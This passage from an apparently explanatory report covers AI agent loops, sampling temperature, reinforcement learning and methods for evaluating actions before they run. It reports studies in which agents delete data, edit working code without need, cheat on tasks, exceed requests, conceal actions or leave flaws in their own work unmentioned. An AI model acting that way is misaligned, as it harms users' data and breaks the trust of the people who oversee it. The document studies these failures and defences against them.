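An agent that always takes the most probable action can get stuck repeating it. If an action fails and changes little, the next context is nearly the same, so the same action is likely to score highest again. A random draw gives the agent a chance to choose a different action on every pass. If an action keeps the top score from the first example, the probability that the agent repeats it five more times is 0.13 at temperature 1, 0.49 at temperature 0.5 and 1 at temperature 0. These figures are only a rough guide, because real scores shift as error messages accumulate in the context.

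In 2022, Yao and colleagues suspected that greedy decoding was making ReAct repeat itself, and newer models have done the same. In *GPTNT*, Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play a bomb-defusal video game in which one model saw the bomb, the other had the manual, and they exchanged messages to solve the puzzles. In preliminary experiments, models at temperatures of 0.3 and below got stuck in loops of unproductive thoughts and actions. Parekh and colleagues therefore used 0.6 for all five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They don't report how often the loops occurred, so the experiments are better evidence of the problem than of any particular temperature threshold.

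The threshold may also depend on how a provider trained its model. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that temperatures below 1.0 may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. By that standard, even 0.6 was too low for Gemini 3 Flash.

*Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) counts retries by diffusion language models, which fill in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. It counts each repeat of an action, or of an alternating pair of actions, as one retry, and reports more retries at the lower temperature in 21 of 24 comparisons. Fewer retries did not always mean better results. In one setting on ALFWorld, the household game from the ReAct experiments, a method with fewer retries than the baseline completed fewer tasks.

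The study of self-directed learning found something similar in Centaur, a model trained to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments. At temperature 0, its choices became significantly more repetitive. Its average score stayed close to the human one, but the individual runs split into a good group and a bad group. Someone who checks only the average could miss this split, which matters if the bad runs cause damage.

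A very small increase in temperature can change how a model acts. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), a study of models playing simplified poker, compares temperature 0 with 0.2. At temperature 0, the study classed all of the assessed play by the model OLMo in one game as "state-blind", its label for choices that don't respond to the state of the game. At 0.2, it classed none of the play that way. Scores for the models' beliefs about the game changed much less, from 0.250 to 0.252 on one measure for a Qwen model. A developer who tests an agent at one temperature and deploys it at another could therefore misjudge how it will act, even if the tests gave a correct picture of its beliefs.

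#### No single best temperature

Orly and colleagues measured the effect of temperature in much more detail, on single questions rather than agent runs. They tested four open-weight models on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. For each question they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2.

Almost every question fell into one of two groups. In the first, the model always answered correctly at temperature 0, and its success rate fell as the temperature rose. In the second, it always failed at temperature 0, and its success rate rose up to some best temperature and then fell. Many questions in the second group needed only slight randomness to move the model off a wrong answer it would otherwise give every time. The best temperature differed from question to question, and the useful temperature ranges overlapped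 less for harder questions.

These results explain why studies of agents don't agree on a best temperature. In *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026), for example, a robot-planning system that compares several candidate actions did best at temperature 1.25, with 60.0% success against 52.6% at temperature 0. That much variety is less useful when a loop draws only one action and has no others to compare it with.

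Orly and colleagues count a question as solved if any one of several attempts is correct, which makes sense if a test can pick out the correct attempt and the wrong ones do no harm. An agent that runs its first proposal on a live server has no such test, and its wrong actions can do harm. Escaping from a loop is good in a game, but on a server the command that ends the loop may be the harmful one. Suppose listing the files has the top score of 2, deleting the backups has a score of 0, and these scores stay the same on every pass. At temperature 0.5, the agent has a 1.6% chance of deleting the backups on each pass, and a 55% chance of doing so at least once in fifty passes. At temperature 0, it would list the files fifty times, which wastes money but leaves the backups intact.

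### What temperature did not change in terminal tasks

Randomness can reduce repetition, but it doesn't seem to help in the same way when an agent ignores an important observation. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) studied this second failure in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, using Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. They placed a file called `solution.sh`, containing the complete solution, in the agent's working folder and recorded whether the agent came across the file and whether it opened or ran it.

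The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b came across the file in 81% of runs but used it in only 37%. How often agents used the file hardly changed when the researchers repeated the test at temperatures of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Reasoning effort and prompting had much larger effects. The model used the file in 11% of runs at low reasoning effort and 37% at high. The rate rose to 53% when the researchers added a message at the moment of discovery asking the agent to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant.

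Engländer and colleagues had another model read the reasoning from runs in which gpt-oss-120b saw the file and left it alone. In half of these runs the reasoning never mentioned the file, and in another 45% it mentioned the file without any plan to look at it. None rejected it as a trap, so the agents weren't avoiding it out of suspicion. The results suggest that the model gave too little probability to following up the discovery at any ordinary temperature. A disk-cleaning agent that lists a folder and sees a file named `ONLY_COPY.txt` might pass over it in the same way, but this is a guess, because the experiment measured missed help rather than missed warnings.

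#### Success over repeated runs

The same researchers ran each task ten times, which shows how much an agent's results vary. On the original Terminal-Bench, without the added file, gpt-oss-120b succeeded in 44.5% of runs but solved 67.5% of the tasks at least once, so it failed in about a third of its attempts at tasks it could solve. On SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, it succeeded in 45.9% of runs and fixed 76.2% of the bugs at least once, so it failed in about 40% of its attempts at bugs it could fix.

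A success rate over ten attempts reflects the best run. For an agent with access to the only backups, the worst run matters more, and the benchmark doesn't separate runs that merely failed from runs that would have destroyed something. A user who has watched an agent clean one server properly has seen one draw from this distribution, and the same model may act differently the next time it gets the same request.

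### Who sets the temperature now

In 2023, Auto-GPT users could change its temperature by editing a setting. For many of the strongest closed models, the provider now sets the temperature. From Claude Opus 4.7 through Claude Opus 5, Anthropic returns an error when a request to an Opus model sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports these settings either, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, ignores the values for that model.

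In November 2025, Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* strongly recommended that developers leave the temperature at 1.0. Google (2026) then deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on July 21, 2026, the day it released Gemini 3.6 Flash. That model ignores custom values without returning an error, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, which lists defaults of 1.0 for temperature, 0.95 for top-p and 64 for top-k.

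Ignoring the temperature value is worse for developers than rejecting it, because they get no error message. Schmalbach points out in a blog post on Gemini 3.6 Flash that a request can remain valid while the application loses a control it relied on. A developer who moves an agent from an older Gemini model and keeps `temperature=0` in the code may wrongly believe that the agent's choices are still greedy.

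Google has kept this direction in its newer models. *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, from September 2026, asks developers to remove the sampling settings, and Google Cloud gives the same instruction for the Gemini 4 models. Google also no longer supports requests for several candidate replies in one call. A harness that compares three proposed actions therefore has to call the model three times, which costs more and requires handling the context again for each call.

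In place of temperature, Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* recommends making replies more consistent by choosing a thinking level, which controls how much the model reasons, and by specifying a schema for the reply, though a schema can't determine whether the model chooses `ls` or `rm`. Google Cloud also recommends system instructions with explicit rules. These are arguably better for safety than temperature, because an instruction such as "look for another copy before deleting a backup" can lower the score of the deletion itself. Instructions still only shift probabilities, so the harness can't count on the model to follow them.

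OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is set to "none", according to a table that a user compiled for *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The table covers models up to GPT-5.2. Developers of agents on that model therefore have to choose between controlling how actions are drawn and letting the model reason before it acts. Reasoning is probably more useful for most agents.

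The restrictions also limit what outsiders can learn. Researchers can't test whether Claude Opus 5 repeats itself at temperature 0.2, because Anthropic rejects the request. The study of self-directed learning could try temperature 0 only on the models that allowed it. Much of the detailed evidence about temperature therefore comes from open-weight models, which tend to be smaller or older than the closed models in commercial agents.

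People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can set any temperature (Orly and colleagues went up to 4.2), read the scores used to draw each token, and draw several commands from one context. They can also install kernels like He's that give the same output at any batch size. If an agent deleted a folder and they had saved the context, they could rerun that step and get exactly the same command, or draw a thousand commands to estimate how likely the deletion was.

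## Whether the most probable action is a good action

Temperature controls how often an agent takes its most probable action, but it has no bearing on whether that action is a good one. The case for worrying about a loop without evaluation rests on three premises:

1. A language model that learned from text gives high probability to whatever usually comes next in similar text.
2. What usually comes next can have bad consequences in the situation at hand.
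3. A plain agent loop runs whatever action the model draws.

If all three are true, a plain loop can run a harmful action, and in some situations it will do so with high probability.

The claim about the loop is true of any harness like the ten-line pseudocode, until somebody adds an evaluation. The claim about consequences is modest and hard to deny. Most of the disagreement is about the claim that text determines the probabilities, because developers now train agents on much more than text.

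### Habits learned from text

The most common continuation can easily be bad. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. A coding assistant needs to recognize common programming mistakes in order to fix them, but it should write code like the best programmers in its training data, who may be rare. And if half of all people believe a misconception, a model shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers about it.

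Shell commands pose a further problem because people publish commands that worked on their own machines. Someone who wrote a guide to removing old backups presumably knew what was in the folder. A model can reproduce the command from that guide without any information about what is in the folder on the current machine.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested for what they call frequency bias, a tendency to repeat whichever action appears most often in the context, even if its reward is low. They used Gemma2, a family of small open models from Google, and a bandit game. The player presses one of ten buttons at each step, and each button gives a random reward around its own average. The researchers filled the context with random presses, repeated the last press up to 100 times, and asked the model for its next move.

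The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma2 chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, while the 27-billion-parameter version did so 14% of the time, not far above the 10% expected from random choice. Frequency bias matters for agents because the loop keeps adding the agent's own actions to the context. If a small model has deleted nine temporary folders in a row, a tenth deletion may be probable largely because of the first nine.

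The larger model instead favored the best button it had already tried and left others untested, which Schmied and colleagues call greediness. Over 50 presses, it tried 65% of the ten buttons when it wrote out its reasoning and about 25% when it didn't. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* reports something similar in newer models. People gradually explored the game's goals, whereas most of the five models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either kept exploiting one solution or performed poorly.

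### What reinforcement learning does to the probabilities

The main objection to the argument is that nobody now builds a serious agent from a model trained only on text. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), GPT-5-Codex practiced on real coding tasks and learned to keep running tests until they passed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes much of the ability of today's commercial agents to such training, particularly where a program can check the result. If training makes successful actions more probable, then an action's probability is some evidence of whether it will succeed.

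An idealized result shows how much information. Let p_ref(a) be the probability of action a before reinforcement learning, r(a) the reward for that action, and π(a) its probability afterwards. Training looks for the π that maximizes

```
sum_a π(a) · r(a)  −  β · sum_a π(a) · log( π(a) / p_ref(a) )
```

The first sum is the average reward. The second, which mathematicians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The number β sets the price of moving, so a small β allows large changes. Rafailov and colleagues, following earlier work, derive the policy that maximizes this expression:

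```
π*(a) = p_ref(a) · exp( r(a) / β ) / Z
```

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can show that this policy is the best one by solving the formula for the reward, which gives r(a) = β log(π*(a)/p_ref(a)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the first expression and simplifying leaves β log Z minus β times the divergence between π and π*. Z doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the expression is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

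Rafailov and colleagues state the result for whole replies to a prompt, but it also holds for single actions. Suppose an agent's habitual action has a probability of 0.9 and a reward of 0, and a better action has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1.

| β | Weight of the habitual action | Weight of the better action | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
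| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 2.72 = 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 54.6 = 5.46 | 0.86 |

At β = 1, the model still usually proposes the action it learned from text. The two actions become equally likely at a β of about 0.46, and below that the rewarded action is more likely. The objection is therefore a good one, because strong enough training can turn a rare good action into the usual one.

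The starting probability still matters. If the better action had started at one in a million, its probability at β = 0.25 would be only about 0.005%. Real training also can't reward an action that the model never draws. The formula describes the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

Schmied and colleagues saw a partial effect of this kind when they trained Gemma2 on the bandit games. In contexts with up to ten repetitions, the share of choices that went to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, but it stayed high in contexts with many more repetitions. When they added a reward for pressing untried buttons, the share of buttons the model tried rose from 50% to 70%. Rewarding exploration directly therefore helped, but someone first had to notice that the original reward left it out.

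### Losses that the reward leaves out

The formula also shows what reinforcement learning can't do. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another gives

```
π*(a) / π*(b) = [ p_ref(a) / p_ref(b) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )
```

If two actions earn the same reward, training on that reward does not change the ratio of their probabilities that the model learned from text, however strong the training is. Suppose a grader checks only whether the disk has enough free space. Deleting the only backup and deleting a folder of duplicates would both pass, so training would not make the model prefer deleting the duplicates.

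Training can also make a harmful action more probable if the reward leaves out the harm. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.9 for inspecting the backups folder and 0.1 for deleting it, and each practice run ends after one action. The reward is 1 for deletion, because it frees the space, and 0 for inspection. These are the same numbers as in the table, so at β = 0.25 the agent deletes the folder 86% of the time. In longer runs, the grader usually scores the final result, and training then reinforces the whole run. If an agent removes someone's notes but passes every test, it gets the full reward, and the removal becomes more probable along with its other actions.

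Rare losses are hard to include in practice tasks, even when the grader would catch them. If deleting an old folder destroys the only copy of its files once in 10,000 tasks, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 practice tasks contain no such case, and the model would then learn only from examples in which deletion worked.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company fixed one such omission. Its Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they found a user's edits partway through a task. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during training, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. This is the right kind of fix, and it addresses the loss OpenAI had noticed.

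#### Action bias

The most common training tasks may leave out cases where the right action is to do nothing. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) correctly fixed 200 real software bugs, then gave agents the original bug reports. The right response was to leave the program alone, although agents could edit tests and documentation without penalty. Across five models, agents unnecessarily changed the working code in 35% to 65% of cases.

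The wording of the request had a large effect. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent correctly left the code alone.

| Request | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

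Telling the agents to check first helped only when the request also said that making no change was acceptable. But when the researchers installed an incorrect fix, so that the code did need work, that wording reduced how often Sonnet 4.6 made a change, from 29.3% of cases with the bug report alone to 18.7%. More reasoning hardly helped. GPT-5.4 mini left correct code alone in 61.5% of cases at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference that was not statistically significant.

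Gloaguen and colleagues think the bias probably comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. That is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the training. A model trained only to predict text would likely show the same bias, since a patch usually follows a bug report.

The bias towards action also appears outside bug reports. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks in which an agent should act with versions in which it should hold back. The models averaged 80.6% on the tasks that called for action and 59.1% on the versions that didn't. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, scoring 91.7% and 43.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%), so a strong agent doesn't have to be biased towards action.

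Providers have started to treat the problem as a defect. Google Cloud lists reduced "action bias" among the improvements in Gemini 3.6 Flash and says the model completes read-only diagnostic tasks without making unrequested edits, but it gives no figure for the reduction. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that much of the bias remains in a related situation, where a user complains about code that works. Standard agents, including one using the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, made an unnecessary edit after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. When the agents had to record what they had tested before replying, the range fell to between 23% and 50%.

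### The gap between knowing and doing

Gaps in the reward may matter less than they seem to, because a model that can recognize an action as harmful might give it a low probability even if no grader ever penalized it. Several experiments have tested this by measuring what a model can recognize separately from what it does. Researchers call the difference the knowing-doing gap. "Knowing" here means only that the model gives the right answer when asked, or that researchers can extract the answer from its internal state.

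Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma2 to play the bandit game with a standard algorithm. The algorithm scores each button by its average payoff plus a bonus that is larger for rarely tried buttons, and the player should press the button with the highest score. The model's written calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

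Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found a wider gap with actions that could do harm. They collected 328 runs in which agents using simulated tools had done something risky, and tested nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in three ways:

| Test | Share of correct or safe responses |
|---|---|
| Judge a short description of the situation and the action | Over 98% for every model |
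| Judge the full record of the run | 78.2% on average |
| Continue the run from just before the risky action | 13.3% on average, 25.6% at best |

In one of the descriptions, a user's disk was nearly full and an agent deleted files without checking whether they were important. The models ran at temperature 0, meaning they chose the most probable token at each step, so unlucky sampling can't explain their risky actions.

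These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap. The first test described only risky actions, so a model that always answered "yes, this is risky" would have scored 100%. Tang and colleagues also chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so 13.3% is not a good estimate of how often agents act safely in ordinary use. The models are also old. But the gap between judging and acting did not shrink among the stronger models tested, or in DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt raised the share of cases in which Claude 3.5 acted safely from 18.3% to 55.2%, which suggests that much of the relevant knowledge was available but unused.

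#### Reading the answer from inside the model

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, asked whether a model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes on the way to its next token, shows that it needs a tool. They wrote tasks ranging from 20 + 20 to arithmetic with trillions, and from the capital of France to facts about invented places. They first made six Qwen and Llama models answer without tools, then labelled the tasks each model failed as needing a tool for that model.

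They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict that label from the hidden state just before the model began to write. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked the pair correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The models' actual tool use matched the need for a tool much less closely. For example, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks.

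The probe also ranked 83% to 91% of pairs correctly among tasks of medium difficulty, so it can't only be detecting questions that look hard, such as ones with very large numbers. When Sun and colleagues started each reply with a sentence that matched the probe's prediction, such as "I need to use a tool for this question", the models made 38% fewer tool calls and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. The study measures a milder failure than deleting a backup, because unnecessary searches and calculations mostly waste money.

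Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied how a model's choice of action forms as it reasons. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They estimated the model's belief about its position and the value it placed on each square, then calculated how much value its chosen move lost compared with the best move under that belief. Reasoning reduced the average loss from 0.467, when the model had to choose immediately, to 0.268. In a few cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction but still moved that way.

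The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. In a second measurement that doesn't depend on those estimates, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Where the text contained an explicit decision, the preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens earlier. A warning that a model writes shortly before its tool call may therefore come too late to affect the call.

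#### Newer models and unexpected information

The gap persists in stronger models, in a more complicated form. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 manage an importer's stock in a 26-week simulation. Each week the model placed an order and wrote down any hidden problems it suspected, such as port congestion or a failing supplier. All four models named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week.

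Their results still differed widely. On Deb and Krishnan's scale, a simple rule that orders up to a fixed level and ignores all the symptoms scores 0, and a program that calculates the exact probabilities from the same reports scores 1. The four models scored between −0.23 and 0.62, and two did worse than the simple rule. Those two ran out of stock least often after a correct diagnosis, but judging by their records, they seem to have spent more on preventing shortages than it was worth.

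Engländer and colleagues, who hid complete solutions in agents' working folders, also ran a version with simulated everyday apps, where the help text described a command that would return the full solution to the task. This text appeared in 97.54% of gpt-oss-120b's runs, but the model used the command in only 0.53%. They then compared two copies of another model, trained on successful runs from different collections of tasks. The copy trained on the same kind of app tasks succeeded more often than the copy trained on a wider range of terminal tasks (44.2% against 34.5%), but used the hidden solution less often (3.7% of runs against 6.3%). Training on a narrow set of tasks seems to strengthen a model's usual routine and make it less likely to notice anything unusual.

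### How far "most probable text" describes a 2026 agent

A 2026 agent still writes its actions by drawing tokens from probabilities, so "most probable text" describes the mechanism accurately, but it is much less accurate about where the probabilities come from. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared a version of the model that had only learned to predict text with one that had been through all of its later training. Anthropic took records of runs in which trained models had misbehaved, cut each one off just before the bad action, and drew new continuations from both versions.

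The fully trained version cheated on tasks and exceeded what the user had asked for more often, but it took destructive actions and concealed things somewhat less often. So the tendency to exceed requests came largely from the later training, while destructive actions were already fairly likely as a continuation of the text. Trained models had written the opening of every record, and Anthropic had picked the records because those models misbehaved, so the comparison is probably biased against the trained version.

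In another experiment on an earlier version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model was less likely to take destructive actions when it reasoned first, apparently because the reasoning brought up the risks. This fits the grid results, where reasoning narrowed the gap, though it had little effect on unnecessary code edits.

Destructive actions are rare on average. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, quoted in *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), gives rates of 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol in internal simulations and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. The newer model's rate was about six times as high, so later training does not reliably reduce the problem. A rate of 0.019% could come from a small chance of a destructive action in every situation, or from 19 situations in every 100,000 in which the model takes a destructive action every time.

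A 2026 agent's most probable action can be described as the one that has usually worked in similar graded tasks. A high probability is therefore decent evidence that a test will pass or a command will run. It is weak evidence that the action is safe when the possible harm is rare, when no grader counted it, or when the context gives no sign of it. All three could be true of deleting an old backups folder.

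## What counts as evaluating an action

If a high probability is weak evidence that an action is safe, something else has to judge the action before it runs. A step counts as an evaluation, in the sense defined earlier, only if its result depends on the action's effects, so that a harmful command could get a different verdict from a harmless one. The harness must also act on the result, so that a bad verdict could stop or change the command.

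The definition doesn't require good judgement. A reviewer that blocks harmless commands and allows terrible ones still evaluates them, just badly.

### Hard cases

| Step | Does the result depend on the action's effects? | Can the result stop the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Schema check | No | Yes |
| Auto-GPT's criticism field | Sometimes | No |
| Error message after the command | Sometimes | No |
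| User who approves everything | No | Only in principle |
| Reasoning before the tool call | Often | Yes, if it changes what the model writes |

A schema check doesn't examine an action's effects, and Auto-GPT's harness doesn't use the text in the criticism field to decide whether to run a command. That field would become part of an evaluation if the harness refused to run any command whose criticism mentioned an unchecked backup.

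An error message arrives after the command has run, so it can only influence the next one. That is often good enough for reversible work, such as when an agent edits a program, sees a test fail and restores the old version. Some commands can report their effects in advance. For example, the dry-run option of the file-copying program `rsync` lists the files it would delete without deleting them. A harness that reads this list before allowing the real command has evaluated that command.

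An approval prompt leads to an evaluation only if the user considers what the command would do. If the user presses `y` every time, the prompt only adds a delay. A fixed rule that blocks every command starting with `rm -rf` is a borderline case, because the person who wrote it judged that kind of command in advance, but nobody has judged what the specific command would do to the folder it targets.

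### Reasoning as implicit evaluation

Reasoning comes much closer to an evaluation. Suppose the disk-space agent considers deleting the old backups, notices that nothing in the context shows a second copy, and writes `ls` instead. The model has judged the deletion and prevented it without a second model call, and it could use everything in the context to do so. The harness has nothing to block because the model never proposed the deletion.

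Providers increasingly build reasoning and self-checking into their models. According to Anthropic's model comparison page, *Claude Opus 5*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 always reason before they reply. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 "verifies its own work without being told to" and advises developers to delete self-check instructions written for older models. In its prompting guide, the company also advises removing separate verification steps from older harnesses because it believes they waste tokens without improving quality. According to Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash also verifies its work as it goes, and can use more tokens on long tasks as a result.

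Anthropic's own tests provide some evidence for these claims: Claude Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than the previous model to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. But that result concerns checks on finished work, as do the instructions Anthropic wants developers to remove, such as a request for a final verification step on every non-trivial task. A final check can find a bug in time to fix it but can't restore a deleted folder, so the advice is a poor reason to remove a step that reviews risky commands before they run.

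Anthropic also warns that the models may judge what to do differently from the user. Opus 5 may add steps nobody requested, and Opus 4.6 may act without asking for confirmation, which Anthropic says can lead to unexpected changes.

Even when the model's judgement is good, the harness receives only a tool call, without a risk estimate such as "5% chance that this destroys the only copy". If an agent attached that figure to 1,000 commands, a developer could check whether about 50 of them did so. Developers can request a readable summary of the reasoning, but a summary is hard to compare with outcomes. A developer could get a number by adding a required `risk` argument to the shell tool, and the harness could then refuse any call above 1%. This would be an explicit evaluation, although the same model would propose the command and rate it.

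That 1% limit is a fixed threshold, which reasoning alone doesn't have. Anthropic suggests prompting Opus 5 to make routine judgement calls itself and to stop short of actions clearly beyond the request, so the model has to decide each time whether deleting an old backups folder is routine. How much the model reasons also depends on settings that developers often choose for speed or price. Anthropic lowered the default effort level from high on Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5, though the newer model tends to think more at any given level. Google suggests a lower level on Gemini 3.8 Flash for everyday tasks, which could easily seem to include tidying a disk.

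Reasoning also isn't independent of the proposal. The same model writes both from the same context, so if it misreads "old" as "unneeded" in one, it will probably do so in the other. Reasoning may also justify a choice the model has already made, as the grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues suggested. A reviewing model with a fresh context wouldn't be committed to the plan, though it could share the first model's habits if both were trained the same way.

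### Usefulness and the chance of success

A harness can also compare several actions explicitly. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system that does this to control a robot in an office kitchen. The robot has a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". The language model, PaLM-540B, scores these skills instead of writing an action freely. The harness reads the probability that the model gives to each skill's description as the next step, and treats this as the probability that the skill is useful.

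The system gets the probability of success from another source, a value function. Ahn and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on the robot's attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its output estimates how likely a skill is to work in the current situation. They assume that a failed skill makes no progress, and that a successful one makes progress with the probability given by the language model. The score is then a product:

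```
score(skill) = P(useful | instruction) × P(succeeds | current situation)
```

Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Skill | Useful | Succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The language model ranks picking up the sponge first, but that skill has the lowest product because the robot can't pick up something it hasn't found. The robot looks for a sponge instead. The system adds that step to the text and recalculates the scores, and picking up the sponge now has a high chance of success.

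Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. People judged the plan correct for 84% of the instructions when the system multiplied the language model's probabilities by the value function's estimates, and for 67% when it used the language model's probabilities alone. The gap was widest on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings, where the rates were 64% and 18%. The value function seems to have helped by supplying information about the room that the language model lacked. Ahn and colleagues attribute 35% of the remaining errors to the value function and 65% to the language model.

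The product measures progress but not harm. In the first temperature example, deletion was the most probable of three commands. All three almost always run successfully, so multiplying each probability by 0.99 would leave deletion far ahead. A command like `rm` is dangerous partly because it is likely to succeed. SayCan's method also needs a list of skills to score, but the number of possible shell commands is practically unlimited, so a harness for a shell agent has to draw a few candidates from the model and compare those.

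### Predicting the result before acting

An agent can learn more about an action by predicting what would happen if it ran. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built a web agent called WebDreamer that uses a language model as a world model, meaning a program that predicts how an action would change the agent's surroundings. It works as follows:

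1. The language model proposes several actions, such as clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into a search box, and then removes irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, a model describes how the page would change.
3. A model rates each predicted result as 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if it would be on track and 0 if it would be wrong.
4. The harness averages the ratings over several predictions and runs the action with the highest average.

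This counts as evaluation under both tests, because the ratings depend on the predicted effects and determine which action runs. Gu and colleagues were particularly interested in actions that a website may not let the agent undo, such as submitting an order or creating an account.

Prediction contributed most of the improvement. When Gu and colleagues removed it and asked the model to rate the proposed actions directly, the agent did only slightly better than one that acted immediately. Prediction quality also mattered. With Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, as the predictor, WebDreamer did slightly worse than the agent without look-ahead on two of three benchmarks. After training on 3.1 million examples of web actions and their results, the same model came close to the much larger GPT-4o.

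WebDreamer did best when it predicted one step ahead, and the gains shrank at two and three steps. In longer predictions, the model tended to invent convenient buttons that weren't on the predicted page, so every path started to look plausible. Predicting one step is enough to show that `rm` will empty a folder, but not that someone will need the folder next month.

The rating has the same gap as SayCan's product. For the disk-space agent, a prediction might be "the folder is gone and 38 GB are free". A rater that scores only progress would rate this outcome 1 and listing the files 0.5. Look-ahead would help only if the prediction included the possibility that the backups might be the last copy and the rater lowered its rating for that reason.

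#### When the model has to use the prediction itself

WebDreamer's harness requests the predictions and chooses the action. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) left both steps to the model. They gave nine models, including GPT-5 and several from the Llama and Qwen families, a simulator as an optional tool in games and robot tasks. The simulator ran each action in an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate.

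With access to the simulator, average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 used the simulator in 21% of cases. Llama 4 Maverick used it in over 99%, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. When the researchers instructed the models to simulate actions before running them, average success fell on all four kinds of task.

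The models often simulated only an action they had already chosen and treated a plausible result as confirmation, or kept simulating without making progress. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several alternatives and comparing them, which is close to what WebDreamer's harness does. The contrast between the two studies supports putting the comparison in ordinary code, although they used different tasks and mostly different models. Qian and colleagues didn't test Claude or Gemini, and newer models may use a simulator better.

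### Trying actions and backtracking

An agent can also try an action and go back if the result looks bad, instead of predicting the result. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) applies this to web agents. At each page, the harness draws 20 replies from the model and keeps up to five of the most frequent actions. It runs each action, saves the resulting page for scoring, and continues from the most promising page. A model scores a page 20 times on the same scale of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the harness averages the scores. The search stops when a page scores high enough or the harness has examined 20 pages.

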